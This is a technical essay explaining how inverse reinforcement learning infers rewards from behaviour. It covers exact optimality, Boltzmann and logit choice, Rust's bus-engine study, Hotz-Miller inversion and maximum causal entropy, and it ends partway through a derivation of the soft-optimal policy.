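# How the Boltzmann temperature and entropy regularisation make it possible to infer rewards from Q-values

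## The inference problem, and why exactly optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, which is a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the behaviour and tries to infer the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning to study animals, and that engineers use it for tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can specify.

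Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. The simplest assumption is that the agent always acts optimally. Another is that it favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one, and that a single number, the temperature, sets how random its choices are. Entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's reward, produces this second kind of agent. An observer can recover far more about the reward under the second assumption, because a perfect agent's behaviour reveals so little about it.

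### A commute as a decision problem

Suppose a commuter either takes the train or cycles to work each morning. The states are the situations the commuter can be in: at home, at work on time, or at work late. The actions at home are taking the train and cycling. The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. The train gets the commuter to work on time nine days in ten, and the bicycle does so six days in ten.

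The reward r(s,a) is the immediate gain or loss from an action. Suppose it is −2 for taking the train (the fare), −1 for cycling (the effort), 10 for a working day that starts on time and 0 for one that starts late. Suppose also that nothing after work counts. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. In this example, γ = 0.9.

A policy π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward, and the Q-function gives the same sum separately for each possible first action. The ordinary optimal Q-function, Q*, assumes the best possible choices after that first action. For the commuter:

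Q*(home, train) = −2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 6.1

Q*(home, bicycle) = −1 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 4.4

An exactly optimal commuter takes the train every day.

### From policy to Q-function, and from Q-function to reward

Suppose an observer watches this commuter, whom the literature calls the demonstrator or the expert, and wants to recover the four rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if every state and action keeps recurring, the observer can estimate the policy and the transitions by counting, and these estimates converge to the true probabilities. We can therefore assume the observer knows both exactly, so any remaining ambiguity about the rewards comes from the inference problem itself, not from a lack of data.

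The inference has two steps: from the policy to a Q-function, and from the Q-function to a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) even builds the split into the name of its method, Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward. The second step is easy. By definition, Q*(s,a) equals the reward for a plus the discounted value of the next state, and the value of the next state is the largest Q* available there. Subtracting gives

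r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) max Q*(s',a'),

where the sum runs over next states s' and the maximum over the actions a' available in each. An observer who somehow knew the commuter's Q-values would compute 6.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −2 for the train and 4.4 − 0.9 × 6 = −1 for the bicycle, which are the true figures. Other models of behaviour replace the maximum with a different summary of the next state's Q-values, and the subtraction stays the same.

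This step does need the transitions. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) illustrates this with an adviser who recommends one of several paths, each leading to a different object, such as a treasure or a carrot. The adviser may prefer the treasure to the carrot but not recommend the path to it because it is very hard to reach. An observer who knows the advice but not the terrain would then infer the wrong preference.

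The real difficulty is therefore in the first step. A policy is a list of probabilities, a Q-function is a list of values, and only an assumption about behaviour connects the two. By a standard that goes back to Jacques Hadamard in 1902, a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes little when the data change little. Each condition can fail on its own, so any assumption about behaviour has to be checked against all three.

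### What a perfect agent gives away

If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, the first step yields only inequalities. In every state,

Q*(s, chosen action) ≥ Q*(s, any other action).

For the commuter there is one such inequality. Writing it out in terms of the rewards, and collecting terms, gives

r(train) − r(bicycle) + 0.27 × [r(on time) − r(late)] ≥ 0,

where 0.27 is the discount factor times the train's 0.3 advantage in the chance of arriving on time. That is one constraint on four unknowns. The table lists four sets of rewards that satisfy it. The first gap column shows by how much the train beats the bicycle, and the second repeats the calculation for a slower timetable under which the train arrives on time only half the time.

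| Commuter | Train | Bicycle | On time | Late | Gap now | Gap, slower train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | −2 | −1 | 10 | 0 | 1.7 | −1.9 |
| Cares about nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes trains, ignores the clock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hates cycling, enjoys being late | 0 | −5 | 0 | 10 | 2.3 | 5.9 |

Cao and colleagues give the second and third rows in general form. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Any positive reward on the chosen actions, with zero on all others, also fits any behaviour, but this amounts to saying that the agent acts as it does because it likes to.

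This hardly matters to someone who only wants to copy the commuter, until the timetable changes. The true commuter then switches to the bicycle, while the two with other tastes stay on the train. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so forecasting their behaviour requires knowing the motives behind those rules.

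Knowing some of the rewards can still leave the others undetermined. Suppose the observer knows the rewards the commuter assigns to the fare and the effort, and wants to infer only the value of punctuality. The inequality then implies that arriving on time is worth at least about 3.7 more than arriving late, but the difference could be 4 or 4,000. The commuter behaves the same way across that whole range and switches only at the threshold. More generally, as Cao and colleagues observe, an optimal agent's choice does not vary smoothly with its reward.

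The full set of rewards that fit has a compact description. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it for problems with a fixed number of steps, and with discounting it becomes

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') − A(s,a) × [1 if the demonstrator never takes a in s, otherwise 0].

Here V may be any function of the state, and A any non-negative function. The rewards that fit are exactly those produced by such pairs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) interprets the part containing V as reward shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the demonstrator's policy optimal. The part containing A is the unknown shortfall of each action not taken.

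With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. If the demonstrator takes one action in each state, the rewards consistent with its behaviour are described by n free state values and n(k − 1) free shortfalls, one for each action not taken. That is still nk free numbers, so watching a perfect agent rules out a region of the space of rewards, but the remaining rewards still span all nk dimensions.

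### From Kalman to Ng and Russell

The problem first arose in control engineering, where Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked which performance indices, if any, a given control law optimises. Kalman considered only linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control variable and quadratic costs, and showed that a stable control law is optimal for some such cost exactly when its return difference has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. The return difference is the gap between a signal sent into the feedback loop and what comes back after one trip round it. Some control laws fail this test, so the claim that a controller is optimal is not trivially true within this class.

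Calling a controller optimal no longer rules anything out once the class of allowed costs is large enough. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) allowed the quadratic cost to include a term multiplying the state by the control, and showed that every linear system with nondynamic feedback is then optimal for some such cost. The same is true of reward inference. A fitting reward always exists if rewards may depend on the action, because the observer can reward whatever the demonstrator did. If rewards may depend only on the state, a constant reward may be the only one that fits some policies.

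Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits him with doing so. According to Cao and colleagues, he had already noticed that it was ill-posed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, then proposed a way to choose one.

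Their characterisation, for rewards that depend only on the state, is a list of linear inequalities. Let R be the vector of rewards, P the matrix of transitions under the observed policy, and P(s) and Pₐ(s) the rows of next-state probabilities for the observed action and for some other action a. The values of the observed policy are (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The immediate reward is the same for both actions, so it cancels, and optimality requires

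[P(s) − Pₐ(s)] (I − γP)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every state s and every other action a.

The observed policy is always optimal under R = 0. To find a more useful reward, Ng and Russell chose the one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. Their linear programme adds up the margin between the chosen action and the next best one over all states, subtracts a penalty on the total size of the rewards, and maximises the result with each reward capped.

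We can apply this rule to the commute by extending it to rewards that depend on actions and capping every reward at 10 in absolute value. Let c be the penalty per unit of reward. If c is below 0.27, the programme returns 10 for the train, −10 for the bicycle, 10 for arriving on time and −10 for arriving late. If c is between 0.27 and 1, it returns 10 for the train, −10 for the bicycle and zero for both arrival states, so the inferred commuter does not care about punctuality. If c is above 1, every reward is zero. The same observations support all three answers, and the analyst chooses between them by choosing c. The true commuter, by contrast, dislikes paying for the train and prefers it to the bicycle by only 1.7.

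The maximum margin is therefore a convention. A demonstrator who slightly prefers the train behaves identically to one who strongly prefers it, so no amount of observation can favour a wide gap over a narrow one. Ng and Russell presented their criteria as "natural heuristics", and Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe them as choices that make the answer unique. A margin is still useful in practice. Using their own margin method, Komanduru and Honorio proved that if some reward of unit size separates the observed policy by a margin β, and errors in the estimated transitions disturb the inequalities by no more than β/2, the recovered reward still makes the observed policy optimal in the real environment. This gives an imitator a sound reason to want a margin, but it provides no evidence about what the demonstrator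 wants.

Other conventions give different results. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) maximises the demonstrator's advantage over a policy known to be poor, such as one that acts at random. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still models inverse reinforcement learning as a maximum-margin programme, now with slack variables that allow some violation of the inequalities.

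Averaging over all the rewards that fit is not neutral if every reward between −1 and 1 is treated as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) showed in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that some policies are then optimal for a larger share of rewards than others, so the prior already favours certain behaviour. They built a different region of rewards in which all deterministic policies get equal shares, and worked out the average of those that fit. This average is still one of the degenerate solutions. After rescaling, it is 1 for each action the demonstrator takes and 0 for the alternatives in every state the demonstrator visits.

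### Small errors and rare actions

The third condition, stability, partly holds. Metelli and colleagues compared whole sets of rewards that fit the behaviour, counting two sets as close when every reward in each is close to some reward in the other. By that measure, a small error in the transitions changes the set only slightly.

The guarantee no longer holds once the observer narrows the set of rewards in the usual ways. In one of their examples, the reward depends only on the state and the step, and the demonstrator's action leads to the first of two end states with probability ½ + ε/4. An observer who estimates ½ − ε/4 concludes that the demonstrator prefers the second state. With rewards between −1 and 1, the true and estimated sets are at least 1 apart however small ε is. Requiring a minimum gap between the chosen action and the rest causes the same kind of jump in the estimated set.

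Errors about the policy have even more severe effects. An exactly optimal agent takes an action with positive probability only if that action is among the best. If the commuter absent-mindedly cycles one day in a thousand, exact optimality turns the inequality into an equality, so the train and the bicycle must be worth exactly the same. Cycling every other day would lead to the same conclusion because, as Metelli and colleagues stress, the inference depends on whether the demonstrator ever plays an action, not on the probability of playing it.

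If one colleague cycles to work twice a week and another has cycled once in three years, most people would guess that the first finds cycling and the alternative closer in value. A model that assumes exactly optimal behaviour can't express this guess. A model could express it if the probability of an inferior action depended on how inferior the action is.

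## How economists recovered values from noisy choices, 1959 to 2002

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive weight, and that a person picks an option with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all the available options. A commuter choosing between a train with weight 4 and a bicycle with weight 1 would take the train on 80% of days. Under this rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is available, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

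Luce's weights summarise choices without showing what the chooser is trying to achieve. The economist Daniel McFadden connected them to maximisation. The standard reference is *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972), and *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) surveyed the field of such models, including Luce's. In a random utility model, option i has total utility uᵢ + εᵢ, where uᵢ is the part the observer wants to infer. The shock εᵢ covers everything the chooser knows on the day but the observer doesn't, such as rain or a flat tyre. The chooser always takes the option with the largest total, so the commuter who cycles on an unusual morning isn't making a mistake.

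### From shocks to choice probabilities

The choice probabilities depend on how the shocks are distributed. McFadden's model gives each option an independent shock from the Gumbel distribution, also known as the type I extreme value distribution, for which

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/λ)).

The scale λ sets the spread of the shocks, whose standard deviation is about 1.28λ. It has the same role as the temperature, since a larger λ makes choices more random.

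Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the choice probabilities for λ = 1, and the general case works the same way. Suppose option i's total utility comes to x. Option i wins if every other total is below x, and for option j this has probability exp(−exp(−(x − uⱼ)/λ)). Multiplying these probabilities by the density of option i's total at x gives

(1/λ) exp(uᵢ/λ) exp(−x/λ) × exp(−S exp(−x/λ)), where S = Σ exp(uⱼ/λ).

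To get the overall probability that option i wins, we integrate over x. Substituting t = exp(−x/λ) turns the integral into exp(uᵢ/λ) ∫ exp(−St) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity, and the integral of exp(−St) is 1/S. Therefore

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/λ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/λ).

This is the multinomial logit formula, which is Luce's rule with weights exp(uᵢ/λ). Kang proves that an agent with an entropy bonus follows the same formula. A similar calculation shows that, if the shocks have mean zero, the average utility of the chosen option is λ log Σ exp(uⱼ/λ). This is always larger than the highest uⱼ because the chooser can take advantage of favourable shocks.

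### From choice probabilities back to utilities

Dividing one choice probability by another cancels the sum, which leaves

u₁ − u₂ = λ log(p₁/p₂).

If the commuter takes the train on 80% of days and cycles on 20%, the train's utility exceeds cycling's by λ log 4, or about 1.386λ. Under the assumption of exact optimality, we could infer only the sign of this difference.

The formula also quantifies the guess about the two colleagues. For the one who cycles two days in five, cycling is worth 0.405λ less than the alternative. For the one who has cycled once in three years, or about 700 working days, it is worth 6.55λ less. Comparing these gaps assumes that both colleagues have the same λ. The gaps would be equal if the second colleague's λ were about a sixteenth of the first's.

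Choices determine only the ratio of utility to the scale λ, because doubling λ and every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A commuter with a utility gap of 1.386 and a scale of 1 behaves just like one with a gap of 13.86 and a scale of 10. Economists therefore set the scale to 1 and measure utility in units of the shock. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) do the same for sequential decisions in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, setting the temperature to 1 because behaviour doesn't separate it from the size of the reward.

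Outside information can restore the units. The commuter's true Q-values differ by 1.7, so an observer who knew this difference and saw the 80/20 split would infer λ = 1.7/1.386, or about 1.23.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Unlike a commuter's choice of transport, replacing a bus engine affects costs for years. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher either kept a bus's engine, whose running costs rose with mileage, or paid to replace it. Thirteen years before Ng and Russell's paper, Rust described inferring the objective from the observed states and decisions as an "inverse" problem.

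If mileage were all that mattered, an optimal manager would replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Economists usually handled such variation by adding a random error to the predicted decision. Rust objected that this was inconsistent, because the manager optimises in the theory but departs randomly from the optimum in the statistical model. He argued that the randomness should instead be part of the decision problem, in the form of shocks that Zurcher could see and the economist couldn't. For example, a component failure might make keeping an engine less attractive, and an empty service bay might make replacing it more attractive.

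With Gumbel shocks of scale 1, drawn afresh each month, the solution is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')),

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) log Σ exp(Q(s',a')).

The only change from the ordinary Q-function is that a log-sum replaces the maximum over next month's actions. Zurcher doesn't yet know next month's shocks but can respond to them when they come, so the value of next month's state is the utility of whichever option turns out best, averaged over the possible shocks. If current choices had no effect on the future, the formula would reduce to McFadden's static model.

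Rust estimated the costs with two nested loops. The inner loop solved for Q given a trial set of costs, and the outer loop adjusted the costs to maximise the probability of the recorded decisions. The data covered 104 buses and 8,156 bus-months, with mileage divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in brackets, for a model in which monthly running costs rise linearly with mileage and γ = 0.9999.

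| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Bus-months | 3,864 | 4,292 |
| Replacement cost, in units of the shock scale | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
| Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles, in thousandths of that unit | 4.83 (1.79) | 2.29 (0.64) |
| Replacement cost from company records | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles, in dollars | $3.75 | $1.70 |

The company's records made it possible to convert the model's units into dollars. A replacement cost $9,499, or 11.73 units, so one unit was about $810, and the unobserved considerations in each month's decision had a standard deviation of about $1,040. The estimates also explained why Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles sooner than in the older ones, even though each replacement cost about 25% more. According to the model, the newer buses' running costs rose about twice as fast. (The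 published coefficients put that rise at $3.91 per 5,000 miles, slightly above the $3.75 that Rust reported.)

Rust had the unusual opportunity to question the person whose decisions he had modelled. He showed Zurcher several curves for the monthly chance of replacement and asked which best described the company's practice. Zurcher chose those that flattened out at 7% or 8% after 350,000 miles, which came from the straight-line cost model and a similar one. His choice supports the model's description of his behaviour at high mileages, where there were few data, but it doesn't directly test the inferred costs.

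The discount factor was harder to estimate. When costs were assumed to be linear in mileage, γ = 0.9999 fitted the newer buses significantly better (p = 0.03) than γ = 0, which would mean that Zurcher ignored the future. But when Rust let costs vary with mileage in any way, the two discount factors fitted equally well. The evidence that Zurcher looked ahead therefore depended on assuming a simple relationship between mileage and costs. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, later resolved discrepancies in how the original study and later archives had processed the data, and replicated the 12 sets of estimates and the six tests of whether Zurcher ignored the future.

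The inferred reward depends heavily on the discount factor γ. For the newer buses, the inferred running costs rise about 23 times as fast with γ = 0 as with γ = 0.9999. Rust rejected the steeper rise as implausible, using knowledge of buses rather than the record of choices. The choice of γ also affects forecasts of demand for engines. In the model for the 1975 buses, both values of γ give the same forecast at the actual price of parts, but different forecasts when the price changes.

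The assumption that shocks are independent from month to month was also doubtful. If it held, last month's decision would not help to predict this month's once mileage was known. A test of this prediction found no strong evidence against it for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15) but clear evidence against it for the newer ones (p = 0.004). Rust suggested that lasting differences between buses could explain the result.

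### Inverting without solving the decision problem

Rust's method starts with a guess at the rewards, solves for the resulting behaviour and compares it with the data. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, showed that an observer can calculate differences in value directly from choice probabilities.

With k actions there are k − 1 differences in value and k − 1 free probabilities. Raising the value of one action makes it more likely and every other action less likely. Hotz and Miller wrote these responses as a matrix, proved that it always has an inverse, and concluded from this that no two sets of value differences produce the same probabilities.

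The result requires that the shocks add to the payoffs, have a joint probability density, and can tip the choice between any two actions. The observer must also know the shocks' distribution, which need not be Gumbel and may differ from one situation to another. With Gumbel shocks, the inverse has the explicit formula λ log(p₁/p₂). For other distributions, the observer may need to compute the inverse numerically.

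Gumbel shocks also provide a shortcut to the value of a state. For every action a,

V(s) = Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s).

The last term is the average shock when the agent chooses a. It is large for rare actions because the agent takes them only when the shock is unusually favourable. In the 80/20 example with λ = 1, if the bicycle's Q-value is 0, the train's is 1.386. Both actions then give the same state value, V = 0 − log 0.2 = 1.386 − log 0.8 = 1.609. An observer who knows one action's Q-value and how often the agent takes it can therefore calculate the value of the state without solving the agent's decision problem.

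Hotz and Miller applied their method to married couples in the United States choosing between no contraception, temporary methods and sterilisation. They could easily estimate the choice probabilities, but found it much harder to explain them with a model of what parents gain from children and spend on them. They tried three versions of the payoffs and strongly rejected all three, and the estimated spending per child was implausibly low. Invertibility guarantees that some values match the choices, but a particular theory of where those values come from can still be wrong.

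### One payoff in every state has to come from elsewhere

The observed choice probabilities reveal differences in value between actions in the same state, but these don't fully determine the rewards. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) differences and nk unknown rewards, which leaves n unknowns, or one per state. Watching a perfect agent left all nk dimensions open, so knowing the distribution of the shocks removes most of the ambiguity.

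In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed what an observer must assume to recover payoffs from choices. If the observer assumes a discount factor, a distribution for the shocks, and the current and future payoffs of one reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the data. If the observer changes any of these assumptions, a different set of payoffs can fit the same data perfectly.

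The commute shows how much this matters. If the commuter takes the train on 80% of days and λ = 1.23, the inequality from the case of exact optimality becomes an equation:

r(train) − r(bicycle) + 0.27 × [r(on time) − r(late)] = 1.7.

There are three states, so the observer has to supply three payoffs, one for cycling and one for each way of arriving at work. With the true values of −1, 10 and 0, the equation gives the correct reward for the train, −2. If the observer sets all three to zero, the equation gives +1.7, so paying the fare appears rewarding. Both sets of rewards predict the same 80/20 split.

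Magnac and Thesmar point out that in a one-off choice, the probabilities would reveal the difference between two actions' immediate payoffs. In a sequence of choices, they don't reveal this difference. The train's Q-value is 1.7 higher than the bicycle's, but its immediate reward is 1 lower, so an observer who mistook the Q-value difference for the reward difference would get the sign wrong. An observer who knows the discount factor and the shocks, but no reference payoffs, can still compare certain plans. One plan is to take action a now and the reference action next time, and the other is to take the reference action both times, with optimal choices after that. The data determine the difference in value between these plans, but not how much of it comes from today's payoffs.

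For bus engines, replacement is a natural reference action. Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same whatever its mileage, and set the running cost of a new engine to zero. Replacement then has the same payoff in every state, a single number that can be estimated from the data. These assumptions are reasonable for engines, but many problems have no action whose payoff is so predictable.

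Magnac and Thesmar showed that assuming a final period, or an action that ends the problem, doesn't remove the need for reference payoffs. A restriction across states can be more useful. If two states have equal differences in value between the plans described above but lead to different futures, comparing the choices made in them can reveal the discount factor. Hidden differences between people make inference harder. In a population with two unobserved types, one type's choice probabilities can be almost anything, even when the shocks and the discount factor are known, because the other type's choices can offset them and still match the observed average.

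### How much the shape of the shocks matters

The data contain only choice frequencies. The formula that turns 80% into 1.386 assumes a Gumbel distribution, so the result may reflect that assumption more than the data. One way to test this is to invert the same choices under a different distribution.

Suppose the two shocks are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Their difference then has standard deviation σ√2, so an 80/20 split implies a utility gap of 0.842 × σ√2, or 1.19σ. If σ equals the standard deviation of a Gumbel shock with λ = 1, the gap is 1.53, compared with 1.39 under Gumbel shocks. The table repeats the calculation for other splits. Because the scale is a convention, the last two columns express each gap as a multiple of the gap at 80%.

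| Days by train | Gap, Gumbel | Gap, normal | Multiple, Gumbel | Multiple, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.53 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.98 | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.22 | 3.31 | 2.76 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 5.61 | 4.98 | 3.67 |

Assuming Gumbel or normal shocks gives the same ordering of the value gaps, and nearly the same relative sizes for choice probabilities up to about 95%, but the sizes differ more when one action is rarely chosen. Suppose a plan gives up one advantage that the agent chooses 99.9% of the time in exchange for four that it chooses 80% of the time. If each of the four counts as 1, the advantage given up is worth 4.98 under Gumbel shocks and 3.67 under normal shocks, so the plan is a net loss in the first case and a net gain in the second. A difference in the tails of an unobserved distribution can therefore reverse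 a conclusion about what the agent would prefer.

When there are finitely many states and the payoffs are unrestricted, goodness of fit can't show which distribution is right, because either can reproduce the observed frequencies exactly. Changing the options can help distinguish them. Suppose the commuter who takes the train on 80% of days and cycles on the rest gets a second bicycle, identical except for its colour. Luce's rule gives it the same weight as the first, so train journeys should fall from 80% to 67%. A real commuter would probably still take the train on 80% of days and divide the other 20% between the bicycles. An observer who applied the logit formula to this 80/10/10 split would infer a gap of λ log 8, or 2.08λ, between the train and each bicycle, and wrongly conclude that getting the second bicycle had made the commuter like cycling less.

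Economists recognised this problem early. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model that allows the unobserved influences on different options to be correlated. If two of the options are bicycles, for example, rain would surely make both less appealing. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, kept the logit formula but applied it to groups of similar homes instead of treating every home as a separate alternative.

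Economists can therefore answer the sceptic by changing the distribution when they have reason to doubt it. Hotz and Miller's inversion works for any suitable distribution, so an analyst can check whether the conclusions hold under a different one. Econometricians have also found conditions under which they can infer the distribution itself from the data, for example when some variable affects the transitions but not the payoffs. Assuming exact optimality amounts to assuming that there are no shocks at all, which the wide spread of Zurcher's replacement mileages rules out.

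This answer is persuasive for actions the agent takes fairly often, where plausible distributions give similar values, but much weaker for rare actions. Distinguishing a 99% preference from a 99.9% one requires counting a handful of exceptions in a thousand decisions. Even with an exact count, the estimated size of the preference would still depend on the tail of the assumed distribution.

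## Boltzmann choice and maximum entropy enter reward learning, 2007 to 2010

Machine learning researchers arrived at the logit formula twenty years after Rust, while working on a different problem. Ng and Russell had looked for a way to pick one reward from the many that fit a demonstrator's behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir instead proposed keeping all the candidates and giving each a probability.

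Their method starts with a prior distribution over rewards and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observed action. The update needs a likelihood, which is the probability that a demonstrator with a given reward would take that action. They used

π(a|s) = exp(Q\*(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q\*(s,a')/λ).

This is the Boltzmann policy over Q\*. The name comes from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives a state with energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/T) at temperature T. Ramachandran and Amir wrote α for 1/λ and described α as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. They gave only two reasons for using the exponential, that it makes better actions more likely and that it's easy to work with.

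Suppose an observer considers two candidates for the commuter's rewards equally likely, the true rewards and a reward of zero for everything. With λ = 1.23, the true rewards imply an 80% chance of taking the train each day, and the zero reward implies 50%. After four days by train and one by bicycle, the likelihoods are 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082 and 0.5⁵ = 0.031, so the true rewards have a probability of 72%. If the observer had assumed that the commuter always chooses optimally, the one day of cycling would have ruled out the true rewards.

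Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of Ramachandran and Amir's method. If the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, and the prior is a Laplace distribution favouring rewards near zero, the algorithm returns the most probable reward. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the posterior mean to the most probable reward because the posterior usually has several peaks. They also proved that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss.

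In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's. The demonstrators were a learner stopped just short of the optimal policy and a planner that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither follows a Boltzmann policy, so the likelihood was useful even though it did not match how the demonstrators chose actions.

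However, their formula for the posterior wrongly treats the denominator of the likelihood as a constant, when it depends on the reward. Adding the same positive amount to every reward raises every Q\*-value and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so it shouldn't affect the likelihood, but under their formula the likelihood increases.

### Maximum entropy over whole journeys

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from imitation. Suppose the reward for a car journey is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. An imitator whose journeys have the same average features as the demonstrator's then earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. But many different distributions over journeys have the same average features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy,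 where the entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p log p.

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. When every action has a predictable result, the distribution they chose is

P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature is missing because the weights absorb it.

They tested this formula on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the formula to a fifth of the rest and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from the start and destination alone. The most likely route under the path formula shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% under the Boltzmann policy over Q\* and 72.4% for the fastest route. The path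 formula also gave the drivers' routes about 2.9 times as much probability as the Boltzmann policy did, on a geometric average. Some of that advantage may come from their restricting the path formula to reasonably good routes.

Ziebart et al. (2008) objected to the Boltzmann policy over Q\* because its predictions depend on where routes branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, and the other two share a road out of A before they split. The Boltzmann policy over Q\* gives the separate route 50% and the others 25% each, because it divides the probability equally at each junction. It gives a different split for the journey back. Their formula, which assigns probabilities to whole paths, gives each route a third in both directions.

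### Why the path formula fails when transitions are random

A driver's choice of turn has a predictable result, since turning left at a junction leads to the road on the left. For problems in which actions have uncertain results, the 2008 paper multiplied the path formula by the probabilities of the transitions along the path. This approximation assumed that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

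The commute shows how far wrong it can go. With the true rewards and λ = 1.23, adding up the paths that begin with each action gives these weights:

train: exp(−2/λ) × [0.9 exp(9/λ) + 0.1]

bicycle: exp(−1/λ) × [0.6 exp(9/λ) + 0.4]

The commuter should then take the train on only 40% of days, instead of 80%. Since exp(9/λ) is about 1,500, the paths on which the commuter arrives late contribute almost nothing. The train's greater reliability therefore multiplies its weight by about 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a larger reward for punctuality can't raise this factor further. An observer who knew the fare and the effort, and saw the commuter take the train on 80% of days, would find no reward for punctuality that fits those choices.

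*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces the problem to how the formula values an uncertain future. Leaving out discounting, the implied Q-function is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + λ log Σ P(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')/λ).

The best outcome dominates this sum even when it is unlikely, as if the agent could influence which outcome occurs. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the agent as if it could secure an outcome of probability ½ by giving up only log 2 units of reward (at λ = 1). In the paper's example, a shortcut leads to a reward of 1 half the time and −100 the other half, while a longer route always leads to a reward of 1. With heavy enough discounting, the formula implies that the agent prefers the shortcut.

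Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved the problem by maximising only the entropy of the agent's actions, measured at each step given what the agent knows by then. They called this causal entropy. The entropy of whole paths also includes the entropy of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, applied the idea to taxi routes, pedestrians and multiplayer games.

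Among policies that match the demonstrator's average features, the one with the highest causal entropy is soft-optimal for a reward that is a weighted sum of those features. We can derive the form of this policy directly by giving an agent a bonus for entropy and finding its optimal policy.

### Deriving the soft-optimal policy

Take a single state s and suppose for now that we know Q(s,a) for each action. The agent chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise

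Σ p(a) Q(s,a) + λH(p).

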